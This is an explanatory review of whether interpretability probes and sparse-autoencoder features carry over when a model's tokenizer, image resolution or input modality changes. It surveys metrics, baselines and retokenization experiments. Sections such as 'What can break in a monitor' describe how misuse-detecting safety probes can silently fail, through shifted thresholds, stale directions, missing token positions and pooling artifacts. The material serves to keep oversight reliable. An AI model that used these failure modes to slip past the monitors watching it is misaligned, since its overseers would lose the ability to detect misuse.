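# Do interpretability features survive changes of tokenizer, resolution or modality?

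## What features, probes and input encodings are

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has computed by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers look for properties they can read from those numbers, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack or whether a photograph shows a bird with blue feathers. Some of these readings are used for safety. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small detectors that run on the internals of Google's Gemini models and flag misuse. They outperform language models at the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

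An input encoding is the fixed procedure that turns text, images or sound into a sequence of units before a network computes anything. Developers revise it from one model version to the next, usually for reasons of cost or quality unrelated to interpretability. A detector built on the old encoding may or may not work on inputs encoded the new way.

### Activations

Current language models are transformers, and so are most of the vision and audio models in this literature. A transformer turns each unit of input into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using information from other positions. In the small Google model described in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), the first layer receives a text of L units as a table with L rows and 512 columns, and the last of the 24 layers outputs a table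 of the same shape. Each row of such a table is an activation, which is the vector a network computes at one layer for one position.

Larger models have more numbers in each activation. Gemma 4 12B, a Google DeepMind model whose weights anyone can download, has 48 layers and 3,840 numbers in each activation, according to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026). A prompt of ten units therefore produces 480 activations, or about 1.8 million numbers, which is too many to read by eye.

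### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. The usual kind is linear. It takes an activation x and computes

score = w·x + b

where w is a vector as long as x, b is a single number, and the dot product w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose x = (1.5, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and a threshold of 1 raises the alarm. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score grows as x moves along it. A direction that responds to a recognisable property of the input is one of the two things researchers mean by a feature. A probe or feature with an alarm threshold, running on a model in use, is a monitor.

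The values of w and b come from labelled examples. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which studies how safety probes behave when the underlying model changes, trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign. This kind of probe takes one vector, but a prompt has one at each position, so they must be reduced to a single vector, a step called pooling. That study averages over positions; *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also tries the maximum and the last position, among others. The threshold is set later, using separate data. For the Gemini probes, the developers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted mix of false alarms and misses on a validation set.

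A working probe includes other parameters and settings besides a direction. When the backbone study applies a probe to an updated model, it holds fixed w, b, the threshold, the layer, and the means and standard deviations used to standardize each coordinate of x. All of these came from one model with one input encoding.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a common form, which in slightly simplified notation has two steps:

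z = ReLU(E(x − c) + e)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row per dictionary entry, c and e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z is the sparse code, a long vector that is mostly zeros. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original activation by adding up columns of D, each weighted by the matching entry of z. Those columns are the dictionary, and each entry of z is a feature in the second sense of the word. Training minimises

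‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second (the sum of the absolute values in z) penalises using many features at once, and λ sets their relative weight.

The code is much longer than the activation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) maps the 768 numbers of an image activation to 8,192 features, and the reconstruction accounts for 99.8% of the variance in activations from test images. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen language models, enforces sparsity more directly by keeping only the 50 or 100 largest entries of z.

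Training an SAE does not label its features. One way to label a feature is to collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a stronger language model to describe briefly what they have in common. The label therefore summarizes those examples and is not part of the SAE.

An SAE also belongs to one layer of one model. The Qwen team trained a separate SAE for every layer of seven models. When Google moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, it released a new suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covering every layer of five Gemma 3 models.

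### Tokens, patches and frames

The input encoding for text is a tokenizer, which cuts a string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens. The model looks up a starting vector for each token. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The one for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, documented in Keras' *Qwen3_5Tokenizer*, consists of a vocabulary and a list of merges. To build such a list, developers start from single characters (or bytes), find the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, add the joined pair to the vocabulary and the merge to the list, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches its intended size. To tokenize a new word, the program applies the merges in the order they were added.

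Here are two invented lists of four merges each, applied to the word "probes".

| Step | Merge in list A | Result | Merge in list B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | p r o b e s | | p r o b e s |
| 1 | r + o | p ro b e s | p + r | pr o b e s |
| 2 | e + s | p ro b es | o + b | pr ob e s |
| 3 | p + ro | pro b es | e + s | pr ob es |
| 4 | b + es | pro bes | pr + ob | prob es |

Both lists split the word into two tokens, but in different places, and a model trained with list A never receives "prob" as a single token. The short tokens stay in the vocabulary after longer ones are added, so a model trained with list A can also accept the word as "p", "ro", "bes", although its tokenizer would never produce that split. Retokenization means feeding a model the same string split into different tokens from its own vocabulary.

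For images the unit is a patch, a small square of pixels. Google's Gemma 3 models resize every image to 896 × 896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how a vision encoder (a separate network that processes images first) then divides the image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbours shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 positions per image, each covering a square 56 pixels wide.

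Models receive sound as frames, which are short stretches of the recording. Gemma 4 12B takes audio at 16,000 samples per second and cuts it into frames of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the model projects the 640 raw numbers in each frame directly into the same vector space as text tokens, without a separate audio encoder.

### What developers have changed

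Developers routinely make revisions of this kind. In February 2026, Alibaba enlarged the vocabulary from about 150,000 tokens to about 250,000 for Qwen3.5. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports that the change made encoding and decoding 10 to 60% more efficient across most languages, so the same text usually makes a shorter sequence.

Claude Opus 4.7 went in the opposite direction two months later. Anthropic told customers that its new tokenizer turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as that of Opus 4.6, depending on the type of content. The same release raised the limit on image size from 1,568 pixels on the long edge to 2,576. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, explains how Claude models count image tokens. They cut an image into patches of 28 × 28 pixels, one token each. Older models first shrink a 1920 × 1080 screenshot to 1456 × 819, which makes 52 × 30 =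 1,560 tokens. Models from version 4.7 on keep the screenshot at its original size, which makes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. A patch is 28 pixels wide in both cases, but in older models it covers about 37 pixels of the original screenshot's width. An image of 1000 × 1000 pixels fits under both limits and takes 1,296 tokens either way, so a test set made only of small images would not show the effect of the higher limit.

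Gemma 4 processes images differently from Gemma 3. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, the user now picks a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, and the software resizes the image to fit. In models with a vision encoder, each token averages a 3 × 3 block of 16-pixel patches, so it covers a square 48 pixels wide, compared with 56 in Gemma 3. For audio, Google's *Audio understanding* gives 25 tokens per second for Gemma 4 and 6.25 for the earlier Gemma 3n, so a 30-second clip now takes up 750 positions instead of about 188.

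### Three cases to keep apart

"The encoding changed" can describe quite different experiments, and evidence from one does not carry over to another without argument.

In the mildest case, the model and its weights stay the same and only the encoding of the content changes. For example, "probes" might be split into three tokens instead of two, or the same photograph might be encoded with at most 70 tokens and then with up to 1,120. The activation space is the same, so w and b still apply, and the researcher can attribute any change in the score to the input. This comparison is cleaner for text, because retokenizing preserves every character, while shrinking a photograph destroys detail. A probe that misses a small object at 70 tokens may do so because the object is no longer in the input.

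Comparing two models trained with different encodings is harder. A developer who moves from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, or from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, has to make this comparison, and the tokenizer is never the only thing that changed. Qwen3.5 also has a new architecture and new training data. If an old probe fails on it, the failure is weak evidence about the effect of the tokenizer, because probes can fail without any change of encoding. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests for this by further training two Qwen2.5 models on safety examples and running the old probes on the resulting models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) assumes that linear probes need retraining after a model upgrade and investigates whether an alternative could take fewer resources. A developer can either train a native probe on the new model from labelled examples,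 or make a transferred probe by training one on the old model and mapping it into the new model's activation space.

The same content can also reach one model in different modalities, as when a sentence is typed, photographed or read aloud. Gemma 4 12B accepts all three and sends them through the same 48 layers, so a probe trained on text will run on speech without modification, though it may not detect anything. A sentence that takes four seconds to say fills 100 audio positions, while the typed version might fill a dozen. Each audio position covers 40 milliseconds, which is shorter than most syllables, so a single position need not correspond to a word. A recording also carries a voice and an accent, so its content is not quite identical to that of the typed sentence.

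### What can break in a monitor

*Undercurrent* (2026), a software library for running probes on live models, lets a user attach a probe to the fifth token overall, the last token of the prompt, or the first token the model generates. After a change of tokenizer, the fifth token is a different piece of text. The last token of the prompt is a safer choice because it always exists, though its content may differ. If a probe is attached to a position that never occurs, it still returns a verdict and does not crash, because the library calls its closing step anyway.

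The dimension of the activation can change as well. This is the least dangerous fault, because a vector w with 2,048 entries cannot multiply an activation with 4,096 and the program stops with an error. It can also arise inside a single system: in EmbeddingGemma 2 the vision encoder puts out vectors of 768 numbers, the audio encoder 1,536, and the main network works with 512. The treacherous situation is a match. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, as the tables in *Qwen-Scope* show, so an old probe loads on the new model and returns scores as if nothing had happened. (The layer counts differ, 36 against 32, so "layer 20" does not mean the same depth in both.)

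Those scores may be meaningless, because the direction need not carry over. Suppose a new model's activations are the same as the old ones except for a rotation R, so that x becomes Rx. Every property is as readable as before along the direction Rw, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x, but the old w now points in an arbitrary direction. Real models differ by more than a rotation, but even this idealised case shows that a probe can fail completely while the network still contains the information the probe was trained to detect. Re-encoding the input of a single model does not rotate the space, though the activations can still shift within it.

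The threshold can fail even when the probe's direction still separates harmful prompts from benign ones. In the earlier example, a prompt scored 1.5 and the alarm was set at 1. If the new encoding lowers every score by 0.6, harmful prompts still rank above benign ones, but this prompt scores 0.9 and no longer triggers the alarm. A common measure of probe quality, AUROC, is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. It depends only on ranking, so the shift does not change it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* counts a probe as stale when its AUROC falls by five points or more, and this broken monitor would pass that test. A monitor that takes the maximum score over an image also has more chances of a false alarm when the same screenshot is encoded as 2,691 positions instead of 1,560.

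The software does not check the feature's text label. *Qwen-Scope* identifies feature 6159 in one of its SAEs as a marker of Chinese text, but feature 6159 in another model's SAE has no particular connection to Chinese. Searching for a counterpart by its behaviour is better, but it can still mislead. Stevens and colleagues had found a feature for Brazil in CLIP, a vision model trained on images with captions, that responded to the flag, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana. They searched for its equivalent in DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, and found a feature that responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most strongly showed lamps.

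## How to measure whether a feature survived

The lamp feature in DINOv2 looked like a match on the Brazilian pictures but not on the images that activated it most. Whether a feature "survives" a change of encoding depends as much on the test as on the images. Researchers have four main tests. They count how many SAE features stay active, compare the activations as a whole, check whether a probe still separates positive from negative examples, or edit the feature and watch what the model does. The results are hard to interpret without a baseline, because unrelated texts and random directions rarely score zero.

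### Overlap of active features

Suppose a researcher runs one model and one SAE on two encodings of the same sentence. The first encoding activates a set of features A, the second a set B. The Jaccard index is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of 40 features share 25, they contain 40 + 40 − 25 = 55 distinct features, so their Jaccard index is J = 25/55 ≈ 0.45.

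Two sentences about entirely different things also share features. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, measured this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Unrelated sentences, one in each script, had an average overlap of 0.28 across five Gemma 3 models. A more useful quantity than J itself is the share of the possible gain over this baseline, J₀:

(J − J₀) / (1 − J₀) = (0.45 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 24%

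An overlap of nearly half is thus only about a quarter of the way from unrelated to identical.

The baseline has to come from the same model, the same SAE and the same kind of text. In Karne's data, the baseline fell from about 0.42 in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to about 0.21 in the largest (27 billion). A raw overlap of 0.45 would be 5% of the possible gain over the baseline in the smallest model and 30% in the largest. Karne's larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), used unrelated sentences of nearly the same length and a smaller dictionary, and its baseline between English and Russian was 0.13.

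The index treats each feature as on or off, so a feature that weakens greatly but stays above its threshold still counts as shared. It also penalises a difference in the number of active features. If one encoding activates 40 features and the other activates the same 40 plus 40 more, J is only 0.5 even though every original feature is still active.

J also doesn't help someone who relies on one particular feature. For that, Karne uses a miss rate, the share of cases in which a feature that should fire does not. The miss rate needs a baseline too, because at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, features whose labels described a topic or meaning fired on about 22% of unrelated English sentences. At layer 53 the figure was below 6%.

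### Which positions to read

An SAE produces a code at every position, so the researcher has to choose which positions define A and B. In both studies Karne used the last token, where the model has processed the whole sentence. The follow-up also tried max pooling, which gave overlaps close to 1, and mean pooling, whose results varied erratically from layer to layer. Only the last position separated the comparisons cleanly from their baselines. A researcher who used max pooling without a baseline could have reported near-perfect survival from the same data.

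Linear probes have the same problem. The average of a probe's scores equals its score on the average activation, so under mean pooling the result depends on how many positions a word occupies. In an invented ten-token prompt where each token of one word scores 5 and every other token scores 0, the average is 0.5 if the word occupies one token and 1 if it occupies two.

| How the tokenizer cuts the prompt | Tokens | Mean score | Maximum |
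|---|---|---|---|
| One token per word | 10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Other words cut finer | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Key word in three tokens, each scoring 5 | 12 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Key word in three tokens, only the last scoring 5 | 12 | 0.42 | 5 |

The maximum holds steady here only because no other token scores highly. The score at the last position does not depend on the token count in this way, but it is useful only if the model has carried the property forward to the end of the text and the two endings are comparable, unlike a full stop and half a word. A lower score after re-encoding may therefore come from the pooling rule, even though the feature responds to its word as before. Repeating the comparison with a second pooling rule is an easy way to check.

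### Similarity of whole activations

Two models do not share feature numbers, and their activations may differ in length. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gets around this by comparing how the two models arrange the same inputs. The researcher feeds n inputs to both models, pools each to one vector, stacks the vectors as the rows of two tables, X and Y, and subtracts from every column its mean. Then

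CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is a more intuitive description. XXᵀ lists the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first model, YYᵀ does the same for the second, and CKA is the cosine between those two lists. It runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating one model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. This makes CKA suitable for comparing models, but it also means that a high score doesn't show that a probe can be reused. In the earlier example, where the new model differs from its predecessor only by a rotation R, CKA is exactly 1 even though the old w points in an arbitrary direction in the new model.

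CKA can also stay high when the property a monitor relies on is gone. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that CKA compares principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and weights them by the share of variance they explain. Suppose X has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, the monitor reads the second, and Y keeps only the first. CKA is then 99/√(99² + 1²), which is above 0.9999. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that raw CKA can also be low for networks that represent the same function, because duplicated, rescaled or redundant features change the score.

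A similarity score has to be compared with a baseline, because even unrelated activations score above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this baseline rises with the width of the model and falls with the number of inputs. For two tables of independent Gaussian numbers with n rows and d columns, the score is about d/(n + d). At the width of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 numbers per activation, pure noise would score about 0.80 with 1,000 sentences and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the baseline, so it is better to estimate it from the data.

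To estimate the chance level, they shuffle the rows of Y so that inputs no longer line up, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. They set τ to the value that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ, which has the same form as the share of possible gain above. A researcher who searches for the best-matching pair of layers must repeat the whole search inside every shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, for example, have 36 × 32 = 1,152 layer pairs.

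Calibrating CKA can change a conclusion. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a measure of whether the two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85 after calibration. This measure also has a much lower chance level, about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

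### What a probe can still detect

The owner of a monitor usually cares about something narrower, namely whether the probe still separates harmful inputs from benign ones. AUROC measures this, but guessing scores 0.5, so the share of the signal that a transferred probe retains is

(transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

If chance is 0.50 and, on the new model, a native probe scores 0.90 and a transferred probe scores 0.80, the transferred probe retains 0.30/0.40 = 75% of the above-chance signal. Dividing 0.80 by 0.90 would give 89%, but the same calculation would give 56% for a probe that performs at chance.

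This test needs the native probe because the transferred probe's score alone can't distinguish between two kinds of failure that need quite different repairs. If the transferred probe fails and the native one succeeds, the information is in the activations but its direction has moved. If both fail, no probe of this kind can read the property at that layer under that pooling rule, perhaps because the new encoding has removed it from the input. The same reasoning applies to one model with re-encoded input, where the native probe is trained on the newly encoded examples.

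The ratio becomes unreliable when the native probe is weak. AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.53 give a ratio of 60%, but with a few hundred test examples both could be due to chance. Scoring the same examples with random directions, or with probes trained on shuffled labels, shows roughly how far from 0.5 an AUROC can fall by chance.

AUROC does not evaluate the alarm threshold, which needs its own calibration. It also measures only what the probe can read. For instance, periodic structure can look present in the activations even when a probe cannot read it.

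### Editing the feature

A probe can read a property that the model never uses, so researchers test for use by editing the activations. To remove a feature, they replace each activation x with x − (u·x)u, where u is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. To remove an SAE feature, they subtract its column of D multiplied by its entry in z. To add a feature, they replace x with x + αu for some strength α. They then run the remaining layers on the edited activations. If removing a direction makes a model stop refusing harmful requests under both the old and new encodings, that is better evidence of survival than any similarity score.

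Any large enough edit disrupts a model, so the control is an edit of the same size along a random direction. The number of positions also matters, because adding αu at every position adds it twice as often when a text is split into twice as many tokens. Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, since the model may carry the same information along a second direction. Output probabilities can't be compared token by token between two models with different vocabularies, so the researcher has to compare behaviour, such as how often each model refuses.

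### Two SAEs on the same model disagree

Comparing two models feature by feature requires an SAE for each. SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and different seeds lead to different dictionaries, so the two dictionaries can differ for reasons unrelated to encoding.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how many features SAEs share when they are trained on the same model and the same data in the same order, with only the seed changed. Because the order of dictionary entries is arbitrary, they paired the entries one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once for the encoder's rows and once for the decoder's columns. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each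 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular).

In Pythia 160M, a small research model, two SAEs with about 33,000 entries each shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 entries each shared 30%. Adding seeds only slowly increased the share of features with a match. With nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

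Many of the orphan features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. If the second SAE had come from a model with a new tokenizer, a researcher could easily have attributed this mismatch to how that tokenizer splits abbreviations.

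The size of the problem depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with the ‖z‖₁ penalty than for those that keep a fixed number of entries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, which may inflate the matches between those SAEs.

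Which features go missing matters as much as how many. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Under their looser rule, which accepted any entry with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared nearly every time and about 10% almost never. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features, against 11% of the stable ones. A new tokenizer would probably disturb features for word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, so a comparison without a seed control would tend to find features missing where the tokenizer seems the most likely cause.

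A feature's absence from an SAE's dictionary also does not prove that the model lacks the information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of two SAEs span much the same region of activation space, so the second SAE may have divided that region differently. A linear probe trained directly on the activations does not depend on how an SAE divides them.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data. They compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. For one common design, the share of matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data. Two SAEs can therefore score about equally well on standard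 metrics but share few features. If the SAE for a new model was trained on less data than the SAE for the old one, features will seem to have disappeared.

In November, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, turned to a causal test in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature found by one SAE and, separately, its match from an SAE with another seed. Each removal changes the encoder's output, by δ₁ and δ₂ respectively, and the error of the match is

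ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so a second change in the right direction but half the size would just pass. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. The controls leave little doubt that these passes are real: none of the 3,200 pairs per setting that involved an SAE with random decoder directions passed, and neither did any of 4,608 pairs with shuffled partners.

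Pairs with similar directions could still fail, though. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. Two features can add the same direction to different parts of an image, and comparing only their decoder directions does not detect that.

Features from two different models can't be matched by cosine similarity, because their dictionary entries lie in different activation spaces. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) instead paired features that were active on the same tokens, and used randomly paired features as a baseline. This method requires both models to receive the same tokens, so the paper compared only models with the same tokenizer. Studying a change of tokenizer this way would require aligning the two token sequences first, which adds another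 way for a match to fail.

A workable control is to train at least two SAEs on each model, with different seeds but the same design and amount of data, and to use the same procedure to match features within each model and between the models. Suppose 42% of features match between seeds on the old model, 40% on the new one and 36% across the two models. Then 64% of features have no match across the models, but 58 to 60% have none between seeds on the same model either. Only the difference of 4 to 6 percentage points needs an explanation, and it could come from the tokenizer or from anything else that changed between the models. Without the within-model figures, a researcher cannot attribute a missing match to the tokenizer.

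## The same text cut into different tokens

Retokenization changes neither the model nor the text, so the same SAE works for both tokenizations, and differences between seeds can't affect the comparison. Any change in a score must result from the new token boundaries or the longer sequence they usually produce.

Small edits to a text also move token boundaries. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, changed the spacing and capitalisation of computer code without altering what the code does. For instance, adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" turns the tokens ".factor" and "ial" into "." and " factorial". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model for programming, switched between a right and a wrong answer on about 6% of the affected inputs. The odd formatting may have caused some of those switches, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the new token boundaries.

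### Nine ways to cut one word

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy vocabulary of the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". A tokenizer with this vocabulary turns "revolution" into one token, which is its canonical segmentation. The other segmentations consist of "re" or two letters, then "v", then "ol" or two letters, then "ution" or five letters. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 alternatives, or nine segmentations in all. A text of ten such words has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, segmentations.

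Researchers can't run every segmentation, so they draw a sample. To give each segmentation the same chance, the program counts the ways to finish the word after each possible first token. There is one way after "revolution", four after "re" and four after "r". The program picks among these three tokens with probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, then repeats the process on the remaining letters. Picking the first token with equal probabilities would return the canonical segmentation a third of the time instead of a ninth.

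Uniform sampling is a harsh test because most of the possible ways to segment a word cut it into many small pieces. The nine segmentations of "revolution" average more than six tokens each, while a real new tokenizer would probably use one or two. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) control the severity with a rate p. Their program selects each canonical token with probability p and replaces it with a random segmentation of that token, so p = 0 leaves the tokens unchanged and p = 1 resamples every token. The program can add boundaries but never removes them, and it leaves special tokens alone, such as the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

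### How far the activations move

Jain and colleagues studied OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers also published versions saved during training. They gave it programming problems and recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt. Let h₀ be this activation in some layer for the canonical segmentation, and h₁ to h_S the activations for S other segmentations of the same prompt. Each has a displacement

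x_k = h_k − h₀

The study reports the length of the average displacement, ‖x̄‖, and the variance around it,

V = Σ‖x_k − x̄‖² / ((D − 1)S)

where D is the number of entries in an activation.

For a linear probe, the average displacement and the variance cause different faults. Retokenizing changes the probe's score by w·x_k, since everything else cancels. Averaged over segmentations, the change is w·x̄, which can't exceed ‖w‖‖x̄‖. An average displacement along w shifts a prompt's scores in one direction, which can put them on the wrong side of the alarm threshold. The variance spreads the scores out, so a prompt near the threshold may raise the alarm under one segmentation and not under another. Displacement perpendicular to w doesn't change the score, so a large ‖x̄‖ means only that a probe could fail.

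With p = 0.5, both quantities shrank considerably during pretraining, but neither fell to zero. The developers had not trained the model to treat different segmentations alike, so it acquired this tolerance as a by-product. The model may partly be tolerating small disturbances in general, because prompts with typos, split by the ordinary tokenizer, produced a similar pattern.

In the last layer (layer 32), however, the average displacement grew during training for both retokenized prompts and typing errors. According to Jain and colleagues, this layer differs from layer 31 only by a normalisation step, which divides each activation by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The growth therefore reflects a change of scale more than further processing of the text. For example, if activations have a root mean square of 0.5, the division doubles them and roughly doubles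 their displacements. A probe trained after the normalisation would learn smaller weights to match, so the larger displacements alone do not prove that probes do worse there.

Despite these displacements, much of the text's content survives retokenization. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues showed the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B a passage twice, first retokenized and then in canonical form, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Without the first copy, its average surprise was about 2.5 nats per token, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. With the retokenized copy in context, its average surprise fell to about 0.06 nats, which is close to certainty.

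Accuracy on ordinary tasks also holds up, though how well depends on the model. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks and computed how much of its performance under canonical tokenization each model kept.

| Model | Random segmentation | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
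| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

OLMo-2-7B came last, so the displacements that Jain and colleagues measured may be larger than those in other models of its size.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models treat retokenized text as though it contained spelling mistakes. Versions without instruction tuning imitate the apparent mistakes and produce garbled replies, while instruction-tuned versions answer normally. A feature for misspelled text might therefore fire on correctly spelled text. Retokenizing can also improve arithmetic. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of long numbers in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. A probe for the size of a number could conceivably improve too.

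### How a model puts a word back together

A model that has only ever received "France" as one token can still answer a question about F, r, a, n, c, e. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the missing word inside the network. They cut questions into single characters and compared the activation at every position with the model's input embeddings, the starting vectors it looks up for its tokens. At each position they kept the five best-matching tokens. The recovery score of a layer is the share of the text's canonical tokens that turn up anywhere in these lists:

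R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

T is the set of distinct canonical tokens, and P is the set of all tokens on the lists. If a question has ten distinct canonical tokens and seven of them appear on the lists, R is 70%.

The table gives the range over four sets of multiple-choice questions. The recovery score is that of the best layer.

| Model | Canonical accuracy | Points lost with single characters | Recovery score |
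|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 | 95.7–96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3–95.6% | 2.3–9.1 | 51.1–55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.9–88.6% | 30.8–35.8 | 55.9–71.2% |

All three models recover at least half of the words, but the recovery score is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. Llama-3.2-3B recovers more words than Qwen2.5-7B but loses far more accuracy. This is partly a matter of timing, because Llama-3.2-3B recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest in its middle and late layers, perhaps too late to be useful. Qwen may also store words in a form that doesn't resemble its input embeddings, in which case the score would miss them. The pattern is clearer within one model family, where larger models recover more words early and lose less accuracy. On the easiest question set, Qwen2.5 loses 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters,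 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models use the recovered words by removing them. At the positions of a word's characters, from a chosen layer through the last, they subtracted the activation's component along that word's output embedding, the vector the model uses to score the word as a possible next token. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers but hardly at all when it began late. This is consistent with the model using the word only in early layers, though starting the removal earlier also edits more layers, which could account for some of the drop.

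Their second intervention provides stronger evidence. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Yang and colleagues blocked it among the characters of the same word and left all other attention intact. Doing this in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models. In one example, they blocked it only within "France" in a question about the country's capital, and the probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with Rome at 0.17, Berlin at 0.12 and Madrid at 0.07. The model still retained the information that the question asked for a capital, but it had largely lost the information about which country.

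Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced more closely how Llama 2 7B assembles words. They took words that its tokenizer keeps whole and split each one in two. For every split, they measured the cosine similarity between the second-to-last layer's activation at the last piece and its activation at the intact word. The split "po|or" scores 0.91, so the model has essentially rebuilt "poor", but "err|or" scores 0.48 even though its last piece is the same.

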